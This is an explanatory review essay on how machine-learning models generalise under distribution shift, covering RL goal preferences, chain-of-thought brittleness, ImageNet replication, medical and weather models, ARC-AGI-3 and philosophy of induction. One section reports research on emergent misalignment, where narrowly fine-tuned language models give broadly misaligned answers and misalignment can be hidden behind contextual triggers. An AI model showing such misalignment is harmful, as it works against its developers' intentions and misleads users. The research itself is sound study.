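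*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied such preferences in 108 agents trained to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve agents had one goal each, and the other 96 had a second goal in a later stage of training. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, including new shapes and a new colour, with 100 mazes for each pair. Training did not require consistent choices between objects, but when Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 90% of held-out pairs.

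Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with gems and lines. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to their type of network, but the conflicting results suggest that the particular shapes and colours also matter. Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second.

To predict these scores, Brown and Young assume that training changes a few hidden quantities, one for each feature, just enough to give the current goal a fixed value. Let $\phi$ be a list of zeros and ones that says which features the goal has, and let $\phi'$ be the same for another object. If all the quantities start at zero, the other object's value as a share of the goal's is

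$$\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top}\phi}{\|S^{\top}\phi\|^2},$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how readily each feature acquires value.

Suppose $S$ is 2 for every shape and 1 for every colour, with no interactions between features. After training on a red cross, a black cross has $4/5$ of the goal's value and a red ring has $1/5$. If the agent then trains on a black cross, only the missing fifth has to be added, and "black" gets a fifth of that, or 0.04. If the agent had trained on the black cross first, "black" would have got 0.20. This reproduces a pattern in the experiments, where a feature that the two goals shared prevented the new feature from gaining much value.

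This model, with 57 fitted parameters shared by 298 agents, predicted preferences better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. But Brown and Young fitted the parameters to the choices of other agents in the same kinds of test maze, and a developer without such observations would not know $S$. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the order had a fairly small effect overall. The experiments also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one seed for each agent.

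### Step-by-step reasoning with letters

Language models often do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought reasoning. They may have learned a general method or may be reproducing patterns from similar problems in training. It is hard to test which is true of a commercial model, because outsiders do not know what its training data contained. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch on an artificial task.

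The task is to apply two operations in turn to a short string of letters and write down each step. "ROT" replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. On combinations seen in training, the models got every step and answer right. On a new combination of familiar operations they got the whole chain right in 0.01% of cases, and when an operation was itself new they never did. The breakdown is more revealing:

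| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Steps correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROT–ROT, ROT–shift, shift–ROT | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| ROT–shift, shift–ROT, shift–shift | ROT–ROT | 100% | 0.01% |
| ROT–shift | Shift–ROT | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–ROT | ROT–shift | 0% | 100% |

ROT and shift give the same result in either order. For example, both orders turn ABCD into OPQN. This explains the last two rows, where a model that applies the familiar order instead of the requested one writes the wrong steps but still gets the right answer. In the first two rows, the steps are right but the answer is wrong. One therefore cannot infer correct steps from a correct answer, or the reverse.

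Zhao and colleagues also changed the length and format of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to match the trained length. This fits the theorems on length generalisation, though the task is different. Inserting random extra symbols in the question hurt performance more than deleting or replacing symbols. The results were similar for models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and for two existing language models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the task.

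Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They add a theorem that bounds the test loss by the sum of the training loss, a term for sampling error and $2B\Delta$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\Delta$ is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the training and test distributions. If every test problem uses a combination that never occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. The theorem is therefore consistent with the models failing but does not predict that they will.

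The experiments show that a model can write fluent, correct-looking steps without having learned to combine operations in general. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which have been trained on a vast number of combinations. The small models in the experiments above were trained on at most three, which hardly favours a general rule over a list of special cases. In the linear-regression experiments on in-context learning, variety among the training tasks allowed a model to handle new ones. The failure was also easy to repair, since fine-tuning with a proportion of only 0.00015 of the unseen data was enough for the models to learn the new combination quickly. Zhao and colleagues see this as further evidence of pattern matching, but one would expect the same of a model that had learned both operations and lacked only evidence that they could be combined in that way. They acknowledge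 that their task may not capture the richness of natural language, and they cite other studies in which chain-of-thought reasoning partly improved OOD generalisation.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

A model can also carry over far more than its trainers intended. Betley and others (*Nature*, January 2026) fine-tuned language models on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers (ones at odds with their developers' intentions) to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In a replication, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

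As in CoinRun, at least two rules fit the training data. A model could learn to give reckless advice only about money or bad advice about everything, and either rule could produce exactly the same financial answers. It is unclear why training so often produces something like the broader rule.

A high rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning does not by itself show that this has happened. The model may have given some of those answers before, or fine-tuning may have made it less capable or less likely to refuse requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore compares each model with its earlier version on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. It also pairs every harmful training set with a matched harmless one, because the harmful content cannot be the reason for a change that the harmless set also causes. It reports capability, coherence and refusals separately.

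*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the explanation that the model already represents a misaligned character and fine-tuning activates it. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a subspace is a set of directions in which these lists can vary. The researchers identified a subspace associated with the character and removed it from the model's representations throughout fine-tuning.

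| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace of the same size removed | 27.5% |

The third row is an important control, showing that removing an arbitrary subspace does not help. The average coherence score also rose from 85.9 to 96.3 in the second condition, so the model had not simply broken down. In another experiment, adding the subspace to the original model made it broadly misaligned without any fine-tuning, and larger doses increased the effect. These results are strong evidence that the subspace plays a causal role in the models tested. They do not explain why examples on one narrow subject activate the subspace, and a rate of zero on one set of questions does not settle how the model would answer others. Brown and Young cite work by Dubiński and others, also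 from 2026, reporting that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers.

Some questions also bring out much more misalignment than others, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They used the model's internal responses to the questions before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on what the model had already learned. They also varied the learning schedule, looking for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example, but they tried only some schedules, so such a model may still exist.

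Researchers have not agreed on an explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning makes only a very small change to the weights. But different training sets produce different kinds of misalignment, and because studies have used different training setups, nobody has been able to test the competing explanations against one another. The studies' headline rates are also hard to compare, because a figure such as 27.7% or 40.7% is an average over the questions the researchers chose. The effect is so uneven that other questions could give a very different figure.

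## Measurements on changed data and in deployed systems

Most of the experiments in the previous section used training data that researchers had deliberately made ambiguous. Other researchers have taken models trained in the usual way and measured their accuracy on data from a different source.

### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process that had produced the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, trying to change as little as possible. They used the same sources, gave the people who checked the pictures the same instructions, and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model they tried was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

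With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one point. A more serious possibility was that years of reusing the old test images had fitted models to them. If so, the newest models should have gained the least on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with 1.7. This makes the images themselves the likelier cause, though it doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score on the new images by the same amount.

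To check this, Recht and colleagues used the selection frequency of each candidate photograph, the share of paid workers who agreed that it showed the class in question. They drew three ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled photographs by hand.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
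| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A detail of how people filtered correctly labelled photographs changed average accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the difference between the least and most accurate of the study's convolutional networks developed after AlexNet (2012).

The headline drop comes from the first row, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the match was biased. About ten workers judged each candidate, so the measured frequencies were noisy. If seven of ten select a picture, its true frequency may be 70%, or it may be 55% and the measurement came out high by chance. A pool with many doubtful pictures contains more of these overestimates, so matching on the measured frequency yields harder pictures than intended.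 Correcting for this left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from a shift that the careful researchers who built the replication had introduced by accident.

### Predicting one model's accuracy from the accuracy of others

The models ranked in almost the same order on the new images, and their old accuracies predicted the new ones with surprising precision. The relation is closest to a straight line on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $a$. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

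Two models are enough to draw a line. AlexNet scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet test and 44.0% on the new one, while PNASNet, one of the best models of 2018, scored 82.9% and 72.2%. The line through these two points is

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = 0.94\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) - 0.305.$$

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old test. The probit of that score is 0.782, so the line gives $0.94 \times 0.782 - 0.305 = 0.430$, or an accuracy of 66.7%. Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%. The table gives the same calculation for other models, none of which were used to fit the line.

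| Model | Old test | Predicted for new test | Measured on new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0% | 66.3% | 66.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.0% | 61.9% |
| Fisher vectors (a method older than deep learning) | 35.1% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which this would happen. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the accuracy is

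$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

The probit of a classifier's accuracy on any such test set is a linear function of its skill, so the probits on two such test sets are linear functions of each other. The paper does not claim that this is the true explanation. The explanation does show that the line assumes one number per classifier and one number per image are enough to determine the probability of a correct label.

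In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern across more than 3,000 models and many kinds of shift. The table shows a selection of their results. An $R^2$ of 1 means that all models lie exactly on a line.

| Training data | New data | Models | $R^2$ on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
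| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Training longer, adding data from the same source or changing the architecture moved models along the line but not off it. In his thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) reports the same pattern for systems that answer questions about a passage of text, when the passages no longer come from Wikipedia. He suspects that the drops in performance come from the benchmark datasets and are unlikely to be removed by new algorithms alone.

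These regularities predict the new accuracy far more precisely than the theorems that compare distributions, which can predict it closely only if it is nearly equal to the old accuracy. But drawing the line requires labelled data from the new distribution. A hospital that has tested two models on its own patients can estimate how a third would do there, but without labelled cases it wouldn't know the line's slope or height.

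### Why there should be a line at all

Miller and colleagues prove a version of the result for linear classifiers. The two labels are $y = \pm 1$, and the inputs for each label are normally distributed around $y\mu$ in $d$ dimensions with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, adds $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier's accuracies $a_P$ and $a_Q$ before and after the shift satisfy

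$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(a_Q) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 84% accuracy should drop to about 76%. If $\beta/(\gamma\sigma) = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the permitted deviation is about 4 percentage points in 100 dimensions and about 0.1 percentage points in 100,000 dimensions.

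The proof assumes that $\Delta$ is chosen independently of the classifier. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the shift barely affects what the classifier relies on. The line can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, or if the noise's covariance changes shape. Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.44 when they added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

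The red pixel in the earlier examples changes the one thing on which rules A and B disagree, so it is clearly not a random shift with respect to rule B. Whether real shifts resemble the random direction or the pixel is an empirical question.

### Models that do better at home and worse elsewhere

The clearest exception in the results of Miller and colleagues is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. Models classify patches of tissue by whether they contain a tumour, and the new images come from a hospital that prepares and stains its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

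Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse relation in the same data, which is worse than scatter. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions that did better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The pattern was clearer when they trained the last layers to rely on different features from one another. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

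Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling lines merged into a vertical cloud that looks like mere variation between seeds. Comparing architectures didn't reveal the pattern either, because different architectures often learn similar things. In these cases, someone who follows the usual advice and picks the model with the best held-out score will pick one that performs worse than necessary in the new setting.

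Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified conditions that can produce such a reversal. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. They also corrupted labels at random with probability 0.5.

| Training labels | Do the networks fit every training label? | Relation between old and new accuracy |
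|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Corrupted | No | Positive, but weaker |
| Corrupted | Yes | Negative |

To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details irrelevant to the task, called nuisance features. Each has little influence, so the damage on familiar data is small. Suppose a linear classifier correctly gives an example a score of +5 and has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 nuisance features. A shift that lowers each of these features by 1 on average reduces the score by 10, to −5, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. Sanyal and colleagues prove that the probability of such an error approaches one as the number of nuisance features in use grows, provided the shift tends to move them against their weights.

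More data does not fix this, because at a fixed rate of label noise a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the linear experiments, larger noisy datasets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data. However, a noise level of 0.5 is much higher than in most curated datasets, and the reversal also required a shortcut feature. The experiments establish a mechanism but do not measure how common it is.

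### Benchmarks on which a shortcut still works

Ordinary training does surprisingly well on benchmarks meant to expose shortcut features, which many researchers believe are harmful. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many of those benchmarks contain no shift that makes the shortcuts harmful.

In the coloured digits example from the section on comparing distributions, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every setting. If colour is still correct 80% of the time in a new setting, a benchmark built from that setting would score a model that uses the colour shortcut higher than one that uses shape. The shape model does better only if colour is correct less than 75% of the time, and does much better if the relation between colour and label is reversed. *On Domain Generalization Datasets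 as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.) gives a general condition of this kind, that the relation between the shortcut and the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. Under that condition, higher accuracy in training does not reliably go with higher accuracy in the test. Accuracy on the line, where the two rise together, is therefore a warning that the benchmark does not test for shortcuts.

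By this standard, most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues examined are unsuitable. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the kind of case the benchmarks should include. A model learned to recognise a collapsed lung from X-rays that often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. The model would miss the untreated patients who most need it. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for unplanned events that changed real-world correlations, such as a pandemic.

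Higher average accuracy can also hide worse performance on part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of images on which more accurate models did worse. They found coherent groups, some containing more than half of the test images. In one of their examples, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that improved overall got worse for patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. Because the search selects such groups from many possible ones, their existence is less surprising than it sounds, but their size and medical coherence are harder to dismiss.

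The criticism that benchmarks are misspecified is convincing if they are meant to test whether a model relies on shortcuts, but weaker if they are meant to predict how models will perform in use. If the shifts a developer faces in practice resemble those in the milder benchmarks, the developer may be right to keep a useful but imperfect feature, but an audit of benchmarks cannot establish which shifts developers face.

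### Invariance methods and ordinary training

The same dispute affects methods that use several training environments, such as invariant risk minimisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets, each made up of several domains, such as photographs and sketches. They hid one domain at a time for testing, gave every method the same networks and the same 20 random choices of settings, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Under these careful conditions, ordinary training matched the state of the art and beat the best published averages.

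| Dataset | Best published result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST (turned digits) | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home (office and household objects) | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Part of this lead comes from a larger network and more varied processing of the training images, which earlier papers often lacked. This supports the main point, because researchers had been crediting their algorithms for gains that had other causes. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) likewise attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

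Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz spend much of their paper on how to choose settings such as the learning rate, a step that others had left vague. Researchers usually choose settings by accuracy on held-out data, but here they have no data from the test domain. They can pool held-out examples from the training domains, which assumes that the new domain will be similar, or leave out each training domain in turn, which assumes that the domains are like draws from a common source. Choosing settings by accuracy on the test domain itself uses the very data that should be reserved for the final evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

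Defenders of invariance methods have two good replies. First, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that this testbed, called DomainBed, does not account for pretraining. The networks for photographs had already trained on ImageNet, so a hidden domain of photographs was not really unseen. Second, the methods help when the shortcut is simple and changes a lot. On coloured digits with 500 training examples, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that accuracy after the shift was 69% for ordinary training, 72% for invariant risk minimisation and 82% for a model that sees only grey images. With 2,000 examples the figures are 90%, 91% and 93%. Invariant risk minimisation thus has a small advantage over ordinary training, but removing the colour by hand works better than either, though it requires knowing that colour is the problem.

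### Causal features and all features

A common hope is that a model will transfer better if it uses only causes of the outcome. Smoking causes lung disease in every hospital's patients, but how often doctors order a certain scan may vary between hospitals. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this idea in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the outcome, trained models on those alone, and compared them with models trained on all the features.

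The models trained on all features were more accurate in every task, in both the original domain and the new one. Nastl and Hardt also found that causal models did not lose less accuracy in the move. Recent causal learning methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than those Nastl and Hardt had selected. The findings held in checks that allowed for the possibility that some features had been misclassified. Nastl and Hardt advise practitioners to train the best possible model on all the available features.

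This is strong evidence about such tasks, but it does not refute the theory behind causal prediction, which concerns the worst case, where any relation other than the causal one may change. Suppose a causal model is right 75% of the time everywhere, while a model that uses all features is right 80% of the time in ordinary new domains and 40% of the time where a non-causal relation has reversed. The second model is more accurate on average if fewer than one in eight new domains has such a reversal, but a user who cannot tolerate 40% accuracy might still prefer the first. If no domain in the 16 tasks has such a reversal, the comparison cannot show the causal model's benefit, which is the same complaint Salaudeen and colleagues make.

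Datasets also usually omit some causes. If a table omits the severity of a disease, a symptom may be the best available sign of it, but a model restricted to causes could not use that symptom. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) notes that a symptom can support a diagnosis even though it is an effect of the disease.

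The result also agrees with the lottery experiments of Andrews and colleagues, in which models from economic theory had no advantage when only the people changed but a large advantage when the lotteries changed. The domains in such tables are mostly different groups of people, described by the same variables over similar ranges.

### Pneumonia and sepsis

Hospital data contain harmful shifts. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out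 X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The likely reason is that 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia but only about 1% of the NIH images did. A rule that used only the hospital, giving every Mount Sinai patient the higher score, would have an AUC of about 0.86 on the combined data. Networks could tell the two hospital systems apart in more than 99.9% of images. Zech and colleagues then varied the proportions. When pneumonia was equally common at both sites, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one site, the held-out score rose but the Indiana score did not. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a random split can hide such a problem.

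The sepsis example in the introduction comes from Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They applied Epic's model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

| | Developer's figure | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| Share of sepsis cases with an alert | – | 33% |
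| Share of alerts that were for sepsis cases | – | 12% |
| Share of all hospital stays with an alert | – | 18% |

The alerts thus covered nearly 7,000 stays and missed about 1,700 cases of sepsis. Some of the gap in AUC may come from different definitions of sepsis and different ways of counting predictions rather than from distribution shift. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, the cause matters less than the fact that the developer's figure did not hold. Discovering this required outside access to the model and to labelled records.

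### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test of extrapolation, because researchers can remove the extremes from the training data and check the forecasts against what happened. AI weather models are trained on decades of reconstructed weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one such model, FourCastNet, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, another had no tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 (the strongest on the usual scale), and others lacked these strong cyclones in just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific.

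All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast the category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on strong storms in other oceans had some skill in the missing basin. This is roughly what the sections on theory suggest, since a strong storm in a new basin is a new combination of familiar values, while a record storm lies outside the training range.

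The standard score was again useless as a warning, because strong cyclones are too rare to affect average accuracy. Record-breaking weather poses the same difficulty even when no data have been removed from training. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared leading AI models with the European weather centre's main numerical model. The AI models are often more accurate for average weather, but the numerical model was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to underestimate the heat in hot records and the cold in cold ones, and their errors grew with the margin by which an event broke the record. The numerical model has the advantage because it solves equations for the motion of air and heat, which hold for record storms as much as for ordinary ones and did not have to be learned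 from earlier storms.

### Proteins with a missing binding site

Models such as AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predict a protein's shape and how small molecules such as drugs attach to it, using the protein's sequence and the molecule's formula. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, collected about 2,600 experimentally determined structures published after the models' training data ended. The models' accuracy fell sharply as the structures became less similar to those in the training data. A test set chosen only by publication date can therefore overstate how accurate a model is on unfamiliar structures, because many new structures closely resemble old ones.

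In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) changed the amino acids that hold ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, in place on a protein. Without these contacts, ATP should no longer bind there, but the models generally kept placing it in the same pocket. In some variants, bulky replacements filled the pocket, and some predictions put atoms impossibly close together.

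Like the yellow pixel, the altered proteins separate two explanations that make the same predictions for natural proteins. A model may have learned which forces hold a molecule in place, or it may recognise the protein family and reproduce where ATP usually binds. The evidence favours the second explanation in these cases. No laboratory measured the altered proteins, so this conclusion relies on chemists' knowledge of what holds ATP in place, which is sound for changes this drastic but would be a weaker guide for subtle ones.

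### New games and undisclosed training data

All these studies depend on knowing what the training data contained. Outsiders do not know this for the largest AI models, so they cannot tell which test data is in-distribution. Miller and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual line, but networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without any fine-tuning did not. On wildlife pictures, even fine-tuned networks followed a different line. How much accuracy a model loses under a shift therefore depends partly on data outside the experimenter's own training set.

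One response is to look for shortcuts directly. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using cases where a misleading association pointed to the wrong answer. The best model scored 37.9%. The questions were developed from mistakes that one leading model had made on other tests, so low scores were partly to be expected. The models tested are also no longer current.

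Another response is to write tasks that no one has seen. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July the foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores come from games that the foundation does not publish.

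Keeping the games private makes it unlikely that a model has memorised them, but it could still have practised on similar ones. After March every developer knew what sort of game to expect and could have trained on thousands of imitations. For a model trained this way, the private games would be new cases from a familiar distribution, and a high score would show good in-distribution generalisation. If a model had never played anything of the kind, the same score would show extrapolation in a much stronger sense. The score alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months does show that the early failure was not a permanent limit of such models.

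The figure also depends on the harness, the software that passes each observation to the model, keeps a record of earlier moves and controls how much of that record the model sees. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all providers alike. On the same day, the foundation also reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing a long record. The model and the games were the same, so the 37-point difference suggests that many of the failures under the Standard harness came from losing track of a long game rather than from an inability to work out its rules. The 99.9% applies only to the model with that harness, and someone who uses the same model with other software should not count on getting the same score.

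In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues could retrain their agents with the coin in other places and see the behaviour change. Only a developer could run the equivalent experiment here, which would be to train one frontier model with games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and another without them, then give both the same private test in the same harness.

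## How philosophers of science justify carrying a finding to a new setting

A model's good score on one more dataset is not by itself a reason to expect the same score in the next setting. Scientists face the same problem when they know that a substance causes cancer in rats and want to know whether it does in humans, or when a policy works in one city and they want to know whether it would work in another. Philosophers of science have tried to explain what would justify such inferences. They mostly discuss experiments and causal claims rather than learned models, and they use "extrapolation" to mean carrying a finding from the population studied to a different one, called the target.

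### Words with a good record

Goodman's riddle was that the emeralds examined so far support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. His answer was that "green" has the better record. People project a hypothesis when they extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones, and a predicate is entrenched if they have often projected hypotheses that contain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out the resulting rule. A hypothesis is projectible if

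- some examined cases fit it,
- none contradicts it,
- some cases remain unexamined, and
- it overrides every conflicting hypothesis, because those that fit the evidence equally well have less entrenched predicates.

People have projected "green" far more often than "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one. If two conflicting hypotheses are equally well entrenched, the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other.

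Goodman did not claim that this guarantees true predictions, since he accepted David Hume's argument that nothing could. He tried instead to describe how people distinguish good inductions from bad ones. He thought logicians do the same for deduction, adjusting their rules to fit the inferences they find convincing and giving up some inferences to fit the rules, until the two agree.

The main objection is that entrenchment makes the quality of an induction depend on the speaker's language. A community that had always said "grue" and "bleen" would be as justified in expecting the next emerald to be blue as we are in expecting it to be green, though at most one community can be correct. Goodman accepted this, but it is hard to accept for anyone who wants to know what the next emerald will look like. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, adds that facts about entrenchment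 are no easier to discover than facts about which classes matter in nature. Everything that people have correctly called "green" so far is also grue, so one can ask which of the two properties they were projecting.

Corfield's *Projection and Projectability* gives an example in which the familiar word "green" does not show whether a pattern will continue. Every leaf that someone examines from May to October may be green, but nobody expects the same in November. Goodman could fairly reply that earlier years support a hypothesis about autumn colours, also stated in familiar words, but this reply relies on what people know about trees. Corfield likewise thinks we reject "grue" because mineralogy and optics give us no reason to connect an emerald's colour with the date someone first sees it.

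### Facts that license an induction

Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that all induction rests on such facts. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, and chemists infer that all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, but it would be rash to infer that all wax does. Both inferences have the form "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's", so their form cannot explain why only the first is safe. The first is safe because samples of one element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls a fact that justifies an induction its material postulate.

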